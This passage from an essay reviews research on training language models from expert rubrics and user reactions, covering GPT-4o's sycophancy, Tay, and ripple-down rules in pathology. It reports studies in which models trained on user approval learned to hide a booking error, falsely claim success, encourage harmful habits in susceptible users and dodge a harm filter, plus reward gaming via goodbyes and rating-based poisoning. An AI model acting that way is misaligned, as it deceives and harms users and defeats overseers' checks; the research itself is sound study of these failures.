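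A project that pays only for stumpers also collects a lot about the model's weak points but very little about the ordinary cases that fill most of a professional's day. Stumpers can become hard to find, too. A linguist on one long project had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on even the most obscure theories and languages. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. Dzieza interprets this to mean that the project had extracted their know-how. But the model may have improved for other reasons, or what the linguists still knew better may have been hard to put into a question with a checkable answer.

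Dzieza's sources deserve some caution because most used pseudonyms for fear of retaliation, so readers can't check their accounts, and people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. The article does include happier experiences. Katya enjoyed her first project, and one playwright was making $10,000 a month. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, writing under her own name, supports the complaints about instability. In a first-person account excerpted by Longreads (2026), she describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied to Fowler that it tries to give as much notice as possible, and to Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time and that many complainants had expected a full-time job. Mercor did not dispute in either reply that projects stop abruptly. The companies and the workers both have a stake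 in whether the resulting data is considered good, and neither has published a measurement of its quality.

### When the experts disagree

A rubric or a golden output treats one answer as correct. This is safer the more often a second professional would have written the same thing, and researchers have measured how often that happens for some of the tests that experts help build.

Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built GDPval, a test made of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare finished pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. Two professionals agreed 71% of the time, so expertise does not guarantee agreement. InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI had not chosen for professional knowledge, agreed at a similar rate, 72.6%, but the tasks and scoring were different, so the match may be a coincidence.

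Physicians disagree even over narrower questions. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, built HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions against rubrics written by 262 physicians. To check the automatic grading, they had both physicians and a language model judge whether answers met specific criteria. In five of the seven subject areas, the model matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. The model could not have done so if the physicians had all agreed. A rubric breaks a large judgement into smaller ones, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether a reply "clearly" told the patient to seek help.

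An agreement rate says less about the experts than it seems to. If two people judge independently, and each picks the better of two answers with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72.6% then gives a p of about 0.84, so each person is wrong about one time in six. But the same level of agreement would arise if nobody made mistakes and 84% of the profession firmly held one view while 16% held the other. A program should average out mistakes, as models with a teacher-dependent reliability β try to do, but if the disagreement reflects firm views, there may be no error to remove. Asking the same people the same question a month later would help to tell the two apart, because a firm view is more likely than a mistake to be repeated, though it would mean paying twice for every answer.

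Training tends to hide the split in either case. Suppose six out of ten pharmacists prefer paracetamol for some patient and four prefer a different painkiller. If the developers take a majority vote first, the model is trained on paracetamol as the correct answer, with no record of the disagreement. If they keep all ten answers, a reward model can learn that paracetamol wins 60% of the time and score it about 0.4 points higher. But a language model trained to raise its score will lean towards paracetamol for every such patient, limited only by the penalty for changing too much during training. The assistant may therefore never mention the other painkiller, even though four of the ten preferences recorded were for it.

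One consultant whom Yang and colleagues interviewed considered categories too fine if a person can't tell them apart. HealthBench similarly uses a set of 34 criteria that rest on agreement among several physicians. This makes the score more dependable but leaves out contested questions, which are often the ones for which a patient would want a specialist.

Paid experts have little opportunity to put the contested part back. A later reviewer checks their work against the buyer's instructions and may know less about the subject than they do, so it is unclear who can check an expert. Dzieza's sources describe some people losing work because they were too slow and others losing it without explanation. An expert who has rent due and could be dropped without learning why has an obvious reason to write the answer that seems to fit the guidelines.

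## Training experiments on user reactions

According to Dzieza, AI companies turned to paid professionals after training on people's ratings disappointed them. But reactions from ordinary use cost nothing, and there are far more of them than any company could pay for, so researchers have kept training models on real or simulated reactions to see what the models learn. The teachers in these experiments were anonymous chatbot users or language models simulating users, and nobody selected them for professional knowledge. Some of the anonymous users may have been pharmacists, but their remarks are mixed in with everyone else's.

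### What people type next

Much of this work uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 5% repeated a request unchanged. Another 27% tried again with feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so people trying to get something done rarely gave praise as Sophie's players did. After the fifth turn, 83% of the messages were attempts to correct an answer, presumably because satisfied users had left by then.

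Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether users' feedback in conversations can improve a model. They used WildChat and logs from a website where visitors compare models. The little praise they found was unreliable. On the comparison website, many of the praised requests came from people who were trying to get a model to break its rules and encouraged it when it complied. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints.

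For each complaint, a stronger model (GPT-4o-mini) wrote a new answer to the original request, either with or without seeing the complaint. Liu and colleagues then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with the new answers. If the content of the complaints is useful, training on answers that took them into account should produce the better model. The table gives the WildChat results on two tests: MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

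| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved scores on the short questions but lowered them on the long ones. With the other logs, it improved only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, with or without complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid follows clear instructions less closely. That would be a problem for experts who give exact instructions, such as a pharmacist specifying a dose.

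Some of the noise probably came from errors in detecting feedback. On conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### The AI judge's blind spot

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is good but is usually evaluated badly. Without training the model, they gave it a faulty answer and asked for a better one, once with the user's feedback and once without. Some of the faulty answers came from real conversations. The others were good answers that a language model had damaged on purpose, for example by dropping a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones.

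| Source of the faulty answers | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged on purpose | Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86% | 96% |
| Damaged on purpose | Small (Qwen3-8B) | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

For the real conversations, a language model kept only the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of the cases. The rest reflected taste or circumstance, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them. On this estimate, about half of users' corrections would be wrong as general rules. The pharmacist's reason for saying "Not for this patient" applies to every patient with failing kidneys, although the comment looks specific to one person.

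Vaguer feedback helped less. On the damaged answers, the large model's success rate rose by 9 percentage points with feedback that gave the correction, by 6 with feedback that named only the problem, and by 3 with feedback that indicated only that something was wrong. The small model's rate rose by 32, 17 and 10 points. The pharmacist's remark is close to the third kind of feedback.

The real-conversation figures need more caution than the others. A language model decided whether each answer was fixed, by checking whether it did what the feedback asked. One version had been written with that feedback in view and the other had not, which gives the first an advantage even if the user was mistaken. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this measure against human annotation, agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

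κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 80% of the answers fixed, they agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 means they agree on about 76% in total. Kappa was 0.81 on the damaged answers, where everyone could know the error. The damaged answers are therefore better evidence that feedback helps, and the jump from 70% to 89% is a rough figure.

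Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined the usual method of evaluation, asking a stronger model which of two answers is better, on cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. On real conversations, the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose that answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it preferred the other answer or called a tie.

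Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's answers, it chose the corrected one 88% of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, and 72% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback. The judges also seemed to favour improvements in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. Feedback led to more changes of substance.

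This matters more for experts than for casual users. A pharmacist's correction is most useful when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but an AI judge with the same gap may reject the corrected answer. Automatic filters could have the same weakness. For example, Jin and colleagues discarded any rewritten answer that their reward model scored below the original. This removes harmful suggestions, but it might also remove good corrections that the reward model scored too low.

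The blind spot explains part of what Liu and colleagues found. When their reward model compared new answers directly, it preferred those written with the complaint 48% of the time if it was given the complaint and 19% if it was not. The blind spot explains the training results less well, because the test questions were new and no user had complained about the answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to carry over to training but did not test that. Feedback clearly helps a model repair the answer it addresses, but that does not mean it helps the model answer other users' questions.

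### Learning from the reply itself

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on replies without first sorting them into praise and complaint. The program shows the model the same conversation twice, the second time with the user's next message included, and compares how likely the model finds each word of its original answer. Each word (strictly, each token) gets a score:

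A = ln[P(word | request and reply) / P(word | request)]

Training makes words with negative scores less likely and words with positive scores more likely. Suppose the assistant gave "ibuprofen" a probability of 60% when it wrote the order, and gives it 5% after seeing "not for this patient". The score is ln(0.05 / 0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes "ibuprofen" less likely. A word such as "tablet", whose probability stays the same, scores zero. Unlike a thumbs-down, the method can therefore locate the fault within the answer. But the scores depend on how the model interprets the remark. If it attributes the problem to the woman's age instead of her kidneys, it is trained on that mistake.

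Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. After training, an AI judge preferred Qwen3-8B's answers to a reference model's 51.9% of the time, up from 49.3%. The model's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 conversations drawn at random, the first two gains shrank by about half or more, and the score on hard questions fell to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more in the AI judge's comparisons (37.9% to 46.1%) but got worse at the hard questions (9.0 to 7.8).

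These gains are mostly modest, and the selection that produced the better set kept only about 3% of WildChat. The method handled irrelevant replies well. When a user followed a request for an email with a multiplication problem, the scores for the email were close to zero and almost nothing changed.

Training on a single person's tastes worked faster. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match. This is convenient when one person uses one assistant, but if two pharmacists with opposite habits shared an assistant, the second might quickly undo what the first had taught it.

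Jin and colleagues obtained a clearer gain in mathematics. Their simulated users pointed out where a solution went wrong, with remarks like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never gave the right answer. The model revised its solution and was then trained to prefer the revision. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The remarks were reliable because Jin and colleagues built them from records in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. The result suggests that a teacher who reliably finds the faulty step can help without showing the correct one, which would suit a busy expert.

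Training on users' behaviour may also improve different skills from training on what they say. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on behaviour mainly improved an agent's recommendations, while training on the instructions users gave in conversation mainly improved its responses to their concerns.

### What a heart teaches

The largest experiment with real people used a much simpler signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message and add a heart. About one message in a thousand got one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

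The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot to score well on helpfulness and safety. They gave predicted heart reactions no weight in one version, a small weight in another and a larger weight in the third. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
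| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages, while the training made the answers considerably less helpful. The answers also became more cheerful, and the increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The rise in "bye" occurred because people often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the reward model learned this association. Training then led the chatbot to end conversations in order to get hearts. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This would be dangerous in a prescribing assistant, since asking about kidney function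 may be the most useful thing it can do.

The reward model had two other weaknesses that matter for expert work. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract the second weakness.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and warns that users' positive feedback can amplify this tendency. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues present evidence that most sycophancy is present before models are trained on preferences. They tested three open models after each stage of training. On all three tests, the versions trained only on text and example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after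 preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training text may matter more than users' preferences. But their models learned from prepared sets of preferences rather than from the reactions of people using them. Leaving thumbs-up ratings out of training would therefore not produce an honest assistant, but training heavily on users' approval could still make a model worse, as it did in Han and colleagues' live test.

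### Learning every night

Most of these experiments train a model once and then test it. An assistant that learns at work would go on learning from situations that its own earlier training helped to create, and an error could feed on itself. Kongsilp, a researcher at Kasetsart University and the company Decentralized Science, simulated this over weeks and months in 127 runs. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used the same daily routine throughout:

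1. By day, a very small language model attempts 30 tasks. In most runs it shops for a user in WebShop, a simulated online store.
2. After each attempt, a simulated user reacts in words.
3. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to learn from.
4. At night, a training program adjusts a small add-on to the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat the accepted attempts. It also goes over recent lessons again.
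5. On most mornings the model takes an exam of 50 shopping tasks it never practises, with a score from 0 to 100.

Only the judge differed between the first runs, which lasted 14 days. The model began at about 13 points.

| Who decides what to learn | What the judge goes by | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
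| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | – | 14 |

When the model judged itself, its mean score reached 55 on day 7, then fell by about half in a week. With so few runs, its final score was not reliably better than with no learning (p = 0.12). Giving the model the user's words did not prevent the decline. Five such runs lasted a year and ended at an average of 5, while a single year-long run with true outcomes ended at 61. Changing the design of the add-on did not stop the decline either.

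Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge. It read only the user's reaction, not the shopping itself, and did not change during a run, so the learner could not influence it. The first version worked fairly well with users who said plainly whether they were satisfied. The next runs used a second version of the judge and more lifelike users, who might complain politely, change the subject or give up with thanks.

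Two of those five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three, the reader had scored one to three conversations as successes when the user had politely given up. One shopper asked for size 6.5 loafers, got nothing, and left, saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this conversation its top score, so the model trained that night on a failed attempt to buy shoes.

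A single mistake could do this much damage because the reader accepted so few attempts. A model had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad lesson could be most of its training. A model trained on a bad lesson then failed more often, which left fewer good attempts to learn from. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used some version of the reader, seven included a failed attempt among the first night's lessons, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

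The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction clearly judged the result, and scored only those that did. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. On day 14, four of its five runs were between 53 and 60, close to the runs with true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one polite give-up.

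But the four good runs then declined, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most a tenth of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't seem to explain the decline. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs with true outcomes, but earlier runs with even fewer lessons had held up for two weeks. Kongsilp doesn't know the cause, and proposes limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day to test whether having too few lessons explains the decline.

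The models learned less about shopping than their scores suggest. Before training, the model completed a purchase on only 19% of the exam tasks. After 14 days of training with true outcomes, it completed one on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to complete purchases, which the collapsed models had stopped doing. A subtler skill, such as adjusting a dose, might take longer to learn and to lose.

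The comparison between judges is also imperfect. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a failure, and this changed the training data. Kongsilp built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included a near copy of that failure. The third reader's success with the same simulated users is therefore not an independent test.

### When the user can't see the result

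The WebShop users knew whether they had got the right shoes, but the customers in Kongsilp's last experiment did not know the outcome. It used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. A language model played the customer, and the third version of the reader judged how each conversation ended.

The reader correctly recorded that customers sounded satisfied, as it was built to do. But in 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel every upcoming flight. The agent failed to do so, but the customer thanked it and said they needed nothing more. Customers could not see the outcome, so their thanks showed only that the conversation had gone pleasantly.

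How misleading thanks are depends on how often failures earn them. If the agent succeeds at a share s of its tasks, and the reader accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, then the share of lessons that are real successes is:

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline conversations it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so a customer's thanks were a sign of failure. With an agent that succeeds one time in five, about 68% of the retail lessons would be sound, but only about 5% of the airline lessons. The right answer to some airline tasks is a refusal, and customers are probably less grateful for a refusal than for a favour that breaks the rules. An assistant that rightly declines to raise a dose would face the same problem.

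After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger of Kongsilp's two models completed 4% of the exam tasks, down from 23%. Misplaced thanks did not account for all of the loss, since the same model also fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks. The model got better at these, but its score fell sharply on telephone support, which it never practised. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance (p = 0.12). The gap was much larger on airline tasks, where the runs that learned from true successes completed 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions completed 2%.

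All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and the models were tiny by current standards, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models may judge their own work better and may not collapse after one bad night of training. They would not solve the problem of the hidden database, though, because a user's reaction can't reveal what the user didn't know. A pharmacist who thanks the assistant and never learns how the patient fared is in the same position as those customers.

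### Learning to work on the user

Kongsilp's models repeated failures that had earned thanks by chance, but a more capable model may learn how to earn thanks for its failures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, some months before OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for flattering its users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked with simulated users who approved or disapproved of its answers, and training made the approved kind more likely.

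In one setting, users asked for a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and within a few rounds of training the assistant learned not to mention it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

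In another setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to indulge. Some of them, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", approved of answers that encouraged it. The assistant learned to encourage these users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while still giving the others sensible advice. It distinguished the two groups from descriptions of the users' characters and circumstances. When so few users are gameable, an average over all users would hardly show the harm.

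The safeguards only partly worked. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often missed the harmful behaviour to begin with, so a developer who relied on them could have thought the problem was solved.

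Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who rewarded this behaviour, and ran no experiment with real people. They call one of their four settings unrealistic. The models date from 2024, although the same pattern appeared in a larger model with 27 billion parameters. The study shows what this kind of training can produce if some users reward the behaviour, but not how many real users would.

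Domain experts may be harder to flatter about their own subject than the gullible users in the simulation. But their expertise doesn't protect them in the booking case, because anyone who can't see the error message can be deceived about it. An assistant that tells a pharmacist it has "checked the latest blood results" will get the same approval whether or not it has, unless the screen shows whether it checked.

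The users in these simulations reacted honestly to what they saw, but real users may not. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a single malicious user's ratings can change a model's answers for all users. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method, which learns from whatever a user types next, does not by itself distinguish a well-meant correction from a hostile one.

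## Records of systems taught in use

Organisations that let people teach a working system seldom rerun it with one thing changed, as Kongsilp and Williams and colleagues could with their simulations. Their records are logs, apologies and product announcements, mostly written by whoever built or sold the system. But the teachers in these records are real people, and some of the records cover years of use. Domain experts taught the oldest of the systems, which interprets laboratory results. The general public helped to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and programmers taught the models in the code editor Cursor.

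### How a pathologist adds a rule

When a laboratory sends a doctor blood test results, a chemical pathologist may add a comment on what they mean. In the 1980s, a conventional rule-based program called Garvan-ES1 wrote such comments at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces ripple-down rules to the frustration of the people who had to maintain that program. They had come to think that experts never really explain how they reach a conclusion, but instead justify it in a way that suits the case in front of them. With ripple-down rules, the expert therefore identifies what makes a case different from an earlier one and doesn't have to provide a complete theory of the subject.

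Suppose the pharmacist's prescribing assistant ran on such rules. It has a general rule to use ibuprofen tablets for pain, and one exception, to use ibuprofen gel for knee arthritis. The program also stores each case that prompted a rule, called a cornerstone case, with its correct answer. The rules and patients are invented. Kidney function is given in millilitres filtered per minute, where 90 is healthy and anything below 30 is poor.

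| Patient | Age | Kidney function | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: man with a sprained ankle | 34 | 95 | Ibuprofen tablets |
| Stored: woman with knee arthritis | 84 | 68 | Ibuprofen gel |
| New: woman with back pain | 82 | 18 | Paracetamol |

1. The program applies its general rule to the new patient and proposes ibuprofen tablets. The pharmacist rejects this and enters paracetamol.
2. The program asks which features of the case justify the change. The pharmacist picks "over 80".
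3. The program tries the new rule on the stored cases. It would also take the gel away from the 84-year-old, so the program shows her record next to the new one and won't accept the rule yet.
4. The pharmacist compares the two women and adds "kidney function below 30". Now no stored case changes, and the program attaches the rule as an exception to the general one.

Under the finished rule, patients in pain who are over 80 and have poor kidneys get paracetamol. The rule is too narrow, because a 60-year-old with failing kidneys would still get ibuprofen. The pharmacist could have dropped the age condition in step 4, but had no reason to based on the stored cases. The gap will remain until such a patient arrives and somebody notices the mistake. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, call the check "not total validation" because it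 protects only the stored cases.

The first version of the method compared a new case only with the stored case that had prompted the faulty rule. A later version allows several conclusions per report and checks every stored case that the new rule could affect. Experts usually needed to see only two or three stored cases to arrive at a precise enough rule. In the purer versions, nobody edits or deletes an old rule; experts only add exceptions to it. A correction therefore can't erase earlier lessons, as retraining a neural network can.

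### PEIRS and its successors

The first such system in routine use was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, dates it to 1991–1995. A registrar in chemical pathology built about 2,000 rules without a knowledge engineer, all but about 200 of them while the system was in use. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. It went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS and receive its comments.

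Members of the group then helped to found Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, to sell a successor called RippleDown. Company staff train a pathologist for a few days and sometimes write a starter set of rules, and the pathologist adds the rest. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding them took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 or fewer in each later year, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule, which is consistent with the median. These figures exclude the harder part of the work, which is reading the report and seeing what is wrong with it before adding a rule.

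The largest set has about 16,000 rules. According to Richards, adding a rule takes no longer in a large set than in a small one, whereas in traditional systems the work grew with the number of existing rules a new one might contradict.

### Counting the errors

Compton (2013), in *Auto-Validation with RippleDown*, gives detailed figures from six months of logs at 12 laboratories, which ran 185 sets of rules between them. Compton helped originate the method and owns a small share of the company that distributes the paper.

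| April to September 2011 | |
|---|---|
| Reports processed | 7.5 million |
| Reports sent out with no person checking | 85.4% |
| Reports that a person checked | 1.1 million |
| Checked reports that the person changed | 9.7% |
| Changed reports that led to a new rule | 3.5% |

These rates imply roughly 3,700 new rules, or one for every 300 reports checked. Compton considers this the best measure of real errors, because staff changed reports for many other reasons. Some comments were notes to the laboratory's own staff, who deleted them before sending the report. Trainees liked to change the wording to suit their own style, and the senior expert sometimes preferred the original.

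The number of new rules is an imperfect measure of errors, because a new rule appears only if somebody notices a mistake and the senior expert, who often wrote the faulty rule, agrees to change it. One laboratory in the logs checked every one of its detailed letters about bone density and changed only 2.5% of them. It wrote a rule for 53% of the changed letters, or about 1.3% of all the letters it checked, which is four times the overall rate. Counting rules as errors would make this laboratory look unusually error-prone, although it may only have been unusually careful.

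Nobody read the other 6.4 million reports before they went out. However, the program sends the first report of any new kind to the expert for approval, according to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017). The expert can later look up how often staff have released that kind of report unchanged, and set the percentage that may go out automatically. The program picks at random which reports a person still checks.

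How many mistakes this catches depends on the percentage of reports checked. If a laboratory issues 1,000 reports of one kind a month, releases 95% automatically, and gets one in 100 wrong, the 50 checked reports have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one mistake. On average, nine or ten wrong reports would go out unchecked that month.

Compton follows one set of rules as a laboratory gradually stopped checking most of its reports. The share released automatically rose to about 14% after 2,000 cases, 40% after 4,000 and 80% after 8,000. At first, staff changed 7% of the reports they checked. That rate fell to nearly zero after seven new rules, then rose when about half the reports were going out automatically, and the experts wrote another 43 rules. Later the rate dropped to zero again without any new rules. Compton suggests that staff had decided their small changes weren't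 worth making, but the log would look the same if they had stopped reading closely.

In a better test, other experts judge the same reports. Compton describes such a test of Valab, another program, whose rules only decide whether a result can go out unchecked. In a set of 591 blood-cell reports, Valab released 29% of those that the experts' consensus would have held back. The seven experts did not agree much, and individually would have released between 75% and 95% of the reports.

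Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make the program flag unfamiliar cases. It gave a warning whenever a value fell outside the range found in earlier cases that used the same rules. In an early trial, researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program flagged every error but also gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger trials with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all. Checking values one at a time misses odd combinations, such as a pregnancy result for a male patient when earlier cases included both pregnancies and men.

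### Why the method stayed in narrow fields

Ripple-down rules spread beyond pathology. Richards reports that a retail system for Tesco used them for hundreds of thousands of business rules. *Industrial Applications* also lists Medscope, whose software advises pharmacists on drug interactions. Over 1,200 pharmacists have used it. It finds more potential drug problems than they do, though finding more isn't always better. Most of the detailed evidence that experts maintain their own rules still comes from pathology laboratories.

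Part of the explanation is that people heard of the method mainly through former colleagues, which limits how far a method spreads, however well it works. In all but one of the industrial uses the appendix describes, a key person had worked with ripple-down rules before. The exception was YAWL, an open-source program for managing workflows.

Laboratory work also suits this method unusually well. Results arrive as named values that a rule can test, such as a creatinine level of 310. If an expert objects "not for this patient" because of the patient's kidney function, the objection can become a rule only if the system already holds kidney function as a value. Pathologists already read reports as part of their job, so a correction adds only a minute. Where nobody routinely reviews a system's output, someone would have to start before the first rule could be written.

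Some tasks are harder because a program has to reason in several rounds, using its first conclusions to reach the next. In a treatment plan, for example, the choice of one drug affects the dose of another. Compton, Preston and colleagues explain that the check on stored cases relies on each case following the same path through the rules as before. That is easy to guarantee when a program goes through the rules once, but for plans and designs they had only a proposal.

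Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011), in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, used the company's logs to show that pathologists went on adding rules for years. They left open whether experts in other fields would do the same. The logs come from laboratories that kept using the product, so they provide little evidence about people who tried it and stopped.

Hand-written rules can handle unfamiliar data better than methods that learn from labels, an advantage that might matter more now. Researchers at IBM compared such rules with statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from all of India, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

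*Paul Compton's home page* describes more recent work in which researchers have put ripple-down rules around other programs, including ones built by machine learning. The other program's answer stands unless an expert's rule overrides it. If the relevant facts were available as values, a pharmacist could correct a language model this way without anyone retraining it, and a colleague could read every correction.

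### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company already had a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's apology two days later, describes the filters, user studies and stress tests that preceded the launch. Microsoft chose Twitter to reach a large group of people and expected Tay to improve through more interaction.

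Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust, seemingly because the public had taught it to. Ingram (2016) reported the messages the next day. According to *IA y confianza* (Ethics Unwrapped, 2025), a University of Texas case study, one user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon repeated this as fact. Microsoft deleted the worst messages, but new ones kept coming, and the company took Tay offline within 16 hours. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised by Friday.

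The public evidence that users corrupted Tay by teaching it is weak, although people often cite it as an example and Pinhanez uses it as a warning about factions. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate messages for it to post, which required no learning. Microsoft first attributed the inappropriate replies to learning, but in its apology it blamed a coordinated attack on "a vulnerability" that it didn't identify. Settling the matter would require Microsoft's logs or a record of what Tay told people who had not been baiting it.

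Microsoft was watching but could not keep up. Deleting a message did not change whatever had produced it. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one, and because anyone could send messages, a small group of users was enough to find it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users shifted ChatGPT's behaviour by pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, not by attacking it. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

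OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update it discusses added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory, fresher data and other changes. OpenAI believes that together these weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

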